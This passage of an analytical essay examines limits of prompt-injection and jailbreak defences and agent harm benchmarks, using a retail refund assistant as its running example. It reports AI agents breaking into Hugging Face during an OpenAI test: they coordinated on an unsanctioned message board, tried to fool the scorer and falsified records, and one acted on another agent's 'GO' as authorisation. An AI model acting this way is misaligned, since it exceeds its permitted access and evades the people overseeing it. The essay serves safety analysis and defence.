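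This standard is very strict, since a reply can fail it because of what it might conceal. Somebody also has to tell the model the code, and a filter that reads both the email and the reply might detect that. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result does not cover such filters. They also doubted that 2023 models could apply arbitrary codes without a tool for running programs, but many agents now have one.

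Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model itself. They describe its output as a mixture of two sources:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here *P*₋ behaves badly, *P*₊ behaves well, and α is the small weight of the bad source before anyone writes a prompt. Text that is more typical of *P*₋ than of *P*₊ raises the weight of *P*₋. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β, then *n* sentences raise them from roughly α to αe^(β*n*), and the bad source takes over when

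*n* > (1/β) ln(1/α).

The full theorem adds a small term for how completely the bad source takes over. α appears only inside a logarithm, so making bad behaviour rarer helps little. Tests on Llama models suggested values of β between 5 and 20, and values of 1/α between about 66 million and 11 trillion. With β at 5, making the bad source a million times rarer would lengthen the necessary prompt by fewer than three sentences. In one experiment, Llama 2 13B lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicts.

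This result requires *P*₋ to behave badly after every possible prompt and to stay measurably different from *P*₊ however long the text becomes. People often omit these conditions and summarise the result as "any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be brought out". A model that grants a wrong refund once in a million emails, in scattered circumstances, may contain no such source. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two sources from a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Their theorem is a good reason to doubt that training alone can make a model safe, but it is not a proof about every model.

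### Is it impossible to prevent prompt injection?

In July 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case" (Schneier, 2026). A reader objected that the paper behind the remark was about jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

The post doesn't name the paper, but a plausible candidate is *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), from that May. NIST, where Vassilev works, describes it as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts the reasoning of Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. NIST concludes that companies should keep monitoring and updating their defences. Schneier has also used the term "prompt injection" loosely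 before. An earlier post, *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, is about jailbreaks, which are strings that make a chatbot break its own safety rules.

The attacker is the user in a jailbreak but a third party in an indirect injection. In an indirect injection, the harness can identify which text came from outside, and a defence can use that information. A proof about jailbreaks therefore does not automatically apply to indirect injections.

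Two other proofs from 2026 are about injection by name. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same list whether the token came from the company or from a customer. If a detector sees only such a representation and both origins are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is

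½(1 − TV),

where TV measures how far apart the two sets of representations are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At 0.98, the best detector is wrong 1 per cent of the time. From this and two further steps, Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions depend only on what an email means and not on how someone has encoded it.

The argument is weakest in the deeper layers, where each representation also reflects the surrounding text, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of proving it. The guarantee also fits the refund assistant poorly. A model could violate it harmlessly by refusing every email in an unusual encoding, or satisfy it and still lose $900 each time by accepting the false approval in every possible wording. Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which something outside the model authorises tool calls,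 so their result does not apply to the refund service's check.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that rewrites prompts before the model reads them, leaving every safe prompt unchanged and rewriting similar prompts in similar ways. In a series of prompts that become gradually more dangerous until they reach the limit of what counts as safe, the program changes none of the safe ones. It therefore cannot suddenly change the prompt exactly at the limit, and that prompt gets through. A computer has checked the proof. But a prompt exactly at the limit is barely unsafe, and the stronger versions of the result need further assumptions. The result also does not apply to filters that simply reject some prompts, which is how most filters work.

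"We know" is too strong for a claim about all possible systems, but it is fair to say that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a model that reads everything in one stream. The most convincing argument about injection is that two different situations can look identical to the agent. This argument holds only where the agent cannot check the facts.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Even a perfect check of individual messages would miss some harm, because messages can be harmful together when none is harmful alone. Glukhov and colleagues trace the idea to Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which several robots poison someone by each performing an act that seems innocent.

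The refund assistant has a mild version of this problem. Suppose it may answer yes-or-no questions about deliveries. One answer reveals almost nothing, but twenty can distinguish between more than a million (2²⁰) possible addresses. A check that looks at each reply separately would pass all twenty. The company can limit the number of answers, just as it keeps a running total to stop two $30 refunds on a $40 order. Both limits work because code can count answers and add up dollars, but nobody has a similar way to add up the meaning of twenty emails.

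An attacker may also split a harmful task across several models, giving each piece to the model best suited to it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. In some of their tests, a weak model wrote harmless-looking subtasks and a frontier model solved them. Combinations produced insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The researchers conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to misuse without producing a malicious output. A developer that tests its model in isolation, or has only its own records, will not see the whole task.

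Attackers can also spread a request over several messages in a single conversation. Pant and colleagues cite tests from 2026 in which such attacks succeeded 90 to 99 per cent of the time on models with public weights. This problem is easier than one that involves several companies, because a filter could read the entire conversation.

A reasonable objection is that the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, which Glukhov and colleagues admit may be most of the difficulty. Someone who can already design the whole may gain little from a model's help with the parts. How much they gain depends on the task, so the logic alone does not show that the danger is large.

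An agent can also treat permission for one request as permission for another, with no attacker involved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorised the internal request but not the other, which was to message an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The retailer could get the same protection more reliably by having its mail program hold any message to an unknown address.

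### Properties of actions and properties of meaning

A mail program can enforce that rule because the address is part of the action. How much assuming hostile input helps a team depends mostly on whether the property it cares about can also be checked from the action alone.

| Property | What settles it | Can code enforce it for every email? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 | The amount in the refund call | Yes |
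| No refund above what the customer paid | The amount, the order record and earlier refunds | Yes, if the records are right |
| Replies go only to the address on file | The address | Yes |
| Only customers with faulty goods get refunds | The state of a kettle in somebody's kitchen | No, but it can require the customer to return the kettle |
| Replies never misstate the policy | What the words mean | Only if replies use fixed wording |
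| The advice is not misleading | What this customer will take it to mean | No |

The last row is hard to check even when every word is true. "Most refunds arrive within two days" may be accurate, but it misleads a customer whose bank will take a month. To detect this, a reader has to know the customer's situation and guess what the customer will conclude.

A company can make some properties enforceable by restricting what the model can do. Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the provider approves every permitted input and output in advance and the model becomes a large lookup table. The retailer's fixed wording for anything about money is a modest step in that direction. Each such step removes some of the flexibility the company bought the model for.

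An enforceable property may also be only a substitute for the one that matters. The refund limit does not ensure that the company is paying the right people. Forty refunds of $100 are all within the limit, even if all forty customers are lying.

For the rest, the company needs the judgement of a person or another model. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 replies a day and ten are misleading. A second model that catches 90 per cent of those, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good replies, would stop nine misleading replies, miss one and delay about twenty good ones. That check is well worth having, but its rates describe ordinary replies, and an attacker can look for the kind that the second model misses.

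### Low failure rates and separate channels

Failures can still be rare despite these proofs, which are about whether a bad input exists, because an attacker may need a long time to find one. After his pessimistic sentence, Schneier added that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases, and the 2.0 per cent success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts supports that. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, agrees that the leading models are much harder to attack by prompt injection than they were, but is not sure that this will be enough. It may well be enough for the retailer, because the refund cap limits the cost of a rare failure, but it would not be enough for an agent that could empty a bank account with a single mistake.

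Another reply is to change the design that the proofs assume. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that whistling stopped working when a new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tried something similar inside a language model. The harness labels each token as instruction or data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embedding. For data tokens, the model takes the numbers two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

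(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

The same word then has one representation in the company's instructions and another in a customer's email. An attacker cannot forge the label by typing something, because the harness assigns it based on the text's source. The rotation adds no parameters, and developers can add it to an existing model with some further training.

Zverev and colleagues tested this on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They placed a stray instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input, and scored each model on whether it obeyed the instruction only when it was in the instruction part. Scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of the same models with ordinary markers, and usefulness changed little. Injections also succeeded less often, although training included no examples of attacks.

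| Test of indirect injection | Ordinary markers | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks like those in its standard set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

These are averages over small models in single exchanges, without tools and without an attacker who adapts to the defence. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are a reason for caution about any such result. But the experiment weakens one premise of the impossibility proofs. Pant and colleagues rely on company text and customer text sharing the same embeddings, and ASIDE gives them different ones. The two kinds of text still mix in the later layers, where nothing forces the model to follow the label, which may be why more than a quarter of the StruQ attacks worked.

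Better separation should mean that fewer models follow commands hidden in emails. It would help less in the kettle case, because the sentence about the finance department is not a command. Even if a model could identify the customer as the source with certainty, it would still have to judge whether the sentence was true.

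## Harm without an attacker, and how to analyse it

The refund assistant can refuse a refund that the company owes, or tell a customer the wrong deadline for returning a kettle, even if every customer is honest, nobody has tampered with the supplier's training data, and every tool works as described.

The refund cap still works when there is no attacker, because it applies whether an email is hostile or honest. But a team looking for attacks mostly lists what attackers want. It is also unlikely to suspect the company's own refund policy, and a check for tampering will pass a policy that is genuine but badly written.

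### Harm from harmless instructions

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a whole computer. In one of their cases, a user wants a new account with limited rights on a machine. The agent sets up the account but also switches on password login for the entire machine, which makes the machine easier to break into. The user may never notice this change.

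The researchers call this an unintended behaviour, which they define as unsafe behaviour that departs from what the user wanted and arises from harmless instructions and surroundings, "without adversarial manipulation". The agent must work towards the harmful result, usually because it has misread the task. If it understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save, that is a general mistake, which better models should make less often. To tell the two apart, the researchers read the agent's written reasoning, which they admit is an imperfect guide. The distinction is useful for research, but a retailer whose assistant wrongly pays out $40 loses the same amount in both cases.

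Their tool, AutoElicit, searches for such behaviour in two stages. In the first, a language model takes a task from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and proposes a harm that could plausibly happen, along with a small change of wording that makes it more likely. Three models then score the proposals, and the tool discards any that are unrealistic or that ask for the harm. This produced 361 altered but harmless instructions from 66 tasks. In the second stage, the agent carries out an instruction and another model checks the record for harm. If that model finds none, the tool rewrites the instruction based on what the agent did and tries again, up to ten times.

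With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the tool triggered harm in up to 72.5 per cent of the operating-system cases and 60.8 per cent of the multi-application cases. All of these cases came from tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. About one case in ten led to harm that the tool rated high or critical. The more capable Opus 4.5 did no better, with rates of harm of 85.0 and 86.7 per cent on a smaller sample.

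Three researchers reviewed some of the reported harms and confirmed 79.5 per cent of them. If the same share held for the rest, the 72.5 per cent figure would fall to about 58. The agents often caused harm by deleting too much when given a vague request to clean something up. More generally, they did not reliably take precautions by default, such as preserving data or limiting a change to the one account it concerned.

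### Why a search does not give a rate

None of these percentages is the chance that Haiku will do harm on a normal day. That chance is an average over the requests people actually make:

harm rate = sum over all requests *x* of *w*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)

Here *w*(*x*) is the share of requests worded as *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the chance that the agent does harm when it receives *x*. AutoElicit searches for a wording with a high *p*(*x*), regardless of *w*(*x*), and stops when it finds one.

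A search like this gives high figures even if it picks wordings at random, because it makes many attempts. If every wording had a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, ten independent attempts would produce harm at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent of cases. AutoElicit also learns from each attempt, and between 69 and 86 per cent of its successes needed at least one rewrite. Its results would be compatible with a true rate of harm in normal use of one in fifty or one in fifty thousand.

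Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that people had confirmed had caused harm and ran each one three times on seven other agents. This involved no new search, but the instructions had still been selected because they had caused harm before. Depending on the agent, between 35.0 and 53.8 per cent of them caused harm at least once, so these weaknesses are evidently not peculiar to one model. They also seem to last. After another search, Opus 4.6 did harm in 80 per cent of the operating-system cases and 70 per cent of the multi-application cases that had gone worst with Haiku.

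A search is a good way for the retailer to find failures worth fixing, but the retailer would have to sample its own customers' emails to learn how often those failures happen.

### Five ways in, one of them without an attacker

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of 496 tasks, so its results are rates, although the tasks are deliberately hard. It sorts the tasks into five categories by how risk enters, and only the last category needs no attacker. The table gives the average over twelve models.

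| Where the risk comes from | What happens | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Somebody asks the agent to do something harmful | 35% |
| Outside content | An email or web page contains hidden instructions | 9% |
| Skills and tools | A third-party skill contains disguised malicious code | 62% |
| Saved memory | The agent's stored notes contain a malicious rule | 42% |
| The agent's own judgement | The request is harmless but vague, urgent or hard to undo | 41% |

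The category without an attacker has 55 tasks involving email, calendars, files, databases and the like. Each pairs an ordinary request with a situation in which the obvious shortcut does damage. To pass, the agent has to check the situation before acting, then narrow the task, ask for clarification or decline the destructive option. The rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 20.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 (11 of the 55 tasks) to 61.8 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash (34 of 55).

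Opus 4.6 is the most interesting case because it resisted most attacks well. Instructions hidden in ordinary outside content led to an unsafe outcome in at most 0.6 per cent of its runs, and contaminated memory did so in 3.8 per cent. With harmless requests, 20 per cent of its runs ended unsafely. The comparison is rough, since the designers could have made any category easier or harder. Opus 4.6 also graded every run, including its own, but if it was lenient with itself, its true figure for harmless requests would be above 20 per cent.

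Li and colleagues also added three security plug-ins to five of the models, which mostly raised overall scores by a few points. They tested the plug-ins only on the attacks. A plug-in that looks for malicious text would have nothing to find in the other tasks, and they conclude that security which only detects hostile input is not enough.

Newer models have since overtaken all twelve. Two benchmarks from November 2026 are useful for judging these newer models, mainly because they measure harm and useful work together. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) concerns "harmful success", in which a coding agent finishes a harmless task but causes damage along the way. A user who sees the finished task has no reason to look for the damage, and a test that measures only completion counts the run as a success.

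*SEAM* (2026) covers agents that work through a computer's screen, and pairs harmful tasks with harmless twins. In one set of tasks, a group of open-weight and flagship models carried out the harm in 17.5 to 51.9 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 70.9 to 91.6 per cent without it. They completed at least 91.8 per cent of the harmless twins. Five proprietary models did harm far less often, but three of them completed only 24.2 to 65.5 per cent of the harmless twins. An agent can have a low harm rate because it is careful or because it leaves work undone, so the retailer would need both the harm rate and the completion rate on harmless tasks to tell which.

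### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. No person had directed them to do it.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of text called a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

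The fullest account of the agents' goals is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were using an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

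By then the agents already had a way to work out the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them and disqualify anyone who had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Early reports gave a different explanation. Fortune (2026) described agents looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI still lists attempts to look up solutions as a main cause. If METR is right, blocking access to the answers would not have removed the main motive.

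Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it would help the group. Some refused. One agent had decided against running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Failing to treat a message as data is a familiar mistake, and the rule about hostile input would have covered it. The rule does not explain why the agents began looking for ways to cheat, since that started with a genuine task that nobody could complete.

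Several of OpenAI's assumptions failed together.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents in separate environments cannot communicate | They found a way to do so through a service they shared |
| An agent that cannot do a task will give up | Agents rarely stopped, and some took greater risks the longer they worked |
| The safeguards on OpenAI's products also cover its internal tests | This test ran without many of them |
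| Staff will act on early signs | A team noticed the message board activity in late May, but those who handled a related security incident in July did not know its significance |

After an alert on 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to agents using a message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the estimate was made with hindsight, and the response to the June alert suggests that detection was only part of the problem.

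METR's account has limits too. OpenAI set the scope and could redact material, and the investigators could not query the main model involved. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they relied on AI agents to read most of them, though they say such agents are often unreliable. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. However, The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies.

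The same conditions can arise on a smaller scale with the refund assistant, although its five tools and refund cap won't let it break into another company. Suppose the retailer judges the assistant by the share of cases it closes without a clerk, and a customer writes about an order that is missing from the database. The assistant cannot settle the claim, but it can close the case by telling the customer that the money is on its way. OpenAI now trains its models to report broken tasks or stop safely. The retailer could similarly add "cannot settle" to the permitted outcomes and count it as a success when it is correct.

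### Treating the model as the adversary

A security engineer might reply that the rule only needs extending to treat the model as an attacker. Everything the model writes would then count as hostile input, whether or not anyone has sent a malicious email.

This proposal has some support. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Threat modelling for "AI self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure it runs on, came fifth in their ranking of the most cost-effective priorities. Several of the report's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though RAND had independent reviewers check it with those interests in mind.

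The approach would probably have helped OpenAI. A team that assumes its agents want to communicate will examine every service the agents share and will not count on them to stop trying. The refund cap already relies on the same assumption.

But the approach gives little help in deciding which harms to look for. A team guarding against a thief knows to check the payments, because a thief wants money. An assistant that has misread the refund policy has no such goal, and its errors can go in any direction, including denying customers refunds they are owed. The team can imagine a model with any goal, but it still has to get its list of outcomes to prevent from another source.

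The assumption also does not show whether the assistant does its job. An assistant that refuses every claim is useless, even though it stays within every limit and never overpays or sends an address to a stranger. If the retailer took the assumption literally, it would have to discard every reply that code cannot check for accuracy, which is most of them. At some point the retailer has to rely on the model's work, so it needs to know how that work could go wrong.

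### Starting from the losses

Safety engineers use hazard analysis, which starts from the losses an organisation cannot accept and works back to how they could happen, with or without an attacker. One form, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control. In this view, an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components can still send each other the wrong instructions or information.

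Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set out its four steps:

1. Define the losses, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information they get back.
3. For each control action, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Find the causal scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action or hazard.

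Suppose the retailer's policy allows customers to return faulty goods "within 30 days", but it is unclear whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery. A customer orders a kettle on 1 March, and it arrives on 12 March with a leak. The customer emails on 5 April, which is 35 days after the order and 24 days after the delivery. The assistant counts from the order date and refuses the refund, although nobody has been dishonest.

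**Losses and hazards.** The company's threat model already lists money paid out wrongly. STPA covers losses to every stakeholder, so the team adds customers not getting money they are owed. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the assistant decides claims under a rule the company has not settled. The team inverts this hazard into a constraint that the assistant must not decide a claim when the policy supports two answers. A further constraint is that if the assistant has already done so, the company must find the affected customers and pay them.

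**Control structure.** This drawing resembles a data flow diagram, but its arrows stand for authority and feedback.

| Controller | What it can do | What it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy manager | Change the policy, pause the assistant | Weekly refund totals, complaints |
| Clerk | Settle the claims that reach the queue | Only those claims |
| Assistant | Refund, refuse or refer a claim | The email, the order record and the policy |
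| Refund service | Pay or decline | The order record and the bank's response |

The table shows a gap, because nobody reviews refusals unless a customer complains. STPA also records each controller's process model, which is the picture of the situation that guides its actions. The policy manager has always counted the 30 days from delivery and assumes everyone else does too, but the assistant has only the words "within 30 days", with no start date.

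**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the action "refund the customer", they might be as follows.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The assistant refuses the refund on the kettle |
| It takes the action when it should not | It refunds a working kettle because the policy does not define "faulty" |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pays after the customer's bank has already reversed the charge, so the customer gets the money twice |
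| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps applying a longer Christmas returns period in March |

A thief might exploit the second and fourth, so a threat model could well include them. The first is easy to miss because no attacker gains from it.

**Causal scenarios.** The team then goes through each part of the control loop and asks how the customer with the leaking kettle could end up without a refund.

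| Where the fault lies | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The information is right but the decision is wrong | The order record shows both dates, and the assistant counts from the order |
| The information is wrong or late | The courier has not reported the delivery date, so only the order date is available |
| The decision is right but does not take effect | The assistant requests the refund after the day's 40 refunds have gone out, and the request waits in the clerks' queue over a holiday weekend |
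| The decision takes effect but the result is not as expected | The service pays the card used for the purchase, but the customer has closed that account |

The last two scenarios involve controls that the company adopted to stop thieves. The daily cap and the rule about the original card are both sensible, but they can leave honest customers waiting for their money. A threat model would list them only as protections.

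Most of the repairs take little work. The manager can add "from delivery" to the policy. The harness can refer a claim to a clerk when the delivery date is missing. The company can also set an alarm for requests that have waited more than two days, and have someone follow up on payments that the bank returns.

A clerk can fill the gap in feedback by reading a random sample of refusals. Suppose the assistant refuses 100 claims a day, and the unclear deadline causes 1,000 wrong refusals a year, about 2.7 per cent of the total. At $40 each, the company would wrongly keep $40,000 a year of its customers' money. A clerk who read 50 refusals a week would have about a 75 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal in the first week, and a more than 99 per cent chance within four weeks. The clerk would also have to know the intended rule to recognise the error.

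Sampling works here because this fault, unlike a planted trigger, shows up in ordinary emails.

### What hazard analysis found at an AI company

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a harder case. Using public documents from several companies, they modelled a generic AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own software. They looked for ways the company could lose control, meaning that people could no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

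The STPA analysis lists six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the agent works too fast for the people overseeing it to detect a problem and step in. One unsafe control action is that the oversight team shuts an agent down only after it has produced something harmful. The analysis gives two possible causes. The team may see the need to act but lose time on its own approval procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the team.

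OpenAI's incident a month later looked rather like this, with warning signs in May and June and a break-in in July. The analysis was not really a prediction, because STPA lists "too late" as a possible problem for every command. But working through that entry would prompt a company to measure the time from alert to shutdown and to decide who has the authority to act. OpenAI has since done some of this. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

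The second method, STECA, looks for gaps in a system's early design documents. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to the companies' published safety frameworks and to current regulation, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For instance, the sources mention an ability to pause or restrict a model without naming anyone who holds that authority. They name an officer who can allow early internal use of a model, but nobody who can withdraw it. The companies may well have such people but not have said so publicly.

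FRAM, the third method, is used to analyse how ordinary variation can add up to an accident when no control has failed outright. The researchers describe a slow drift in which exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never find anything, and reviewers have more and more code to read. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken oversight. A new model can have the same effect immediately, because the monitoring was set up for the old one.

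They also warn that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Similarly, a clerk at the retailer who first reads the assistant's note that a claim is "outside the 30-day window" will probably agree with it. If staff then use old cases as examples when they revise the policy, the assistant's reading of the deadline could become the official one without anyone choosing it.

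The researchers say that all three methods needed little adaptation and produced findings that testing the model alone would not have. The claim about findings is plausible, since testing a model cannot reveal who has the authority to switch it off. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much a good security team would have found without these methods.

The results also depend on the analysts, since different people would draw different control structures and find different hazards. Language models suggested many of the candidate scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. The researchers did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They also declined to rank the hazards, because public documents do not show how often things go wrong or how much harm results. The retailer is better placed to rank them because it has records of claims, complaints and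 overturned refusals.

Another limit of FRAM is that it assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this assumption would not hold for an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring. Some of the agents in OpenAI's test tried to falsify records of their actions, although METR found that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer and not the staff.
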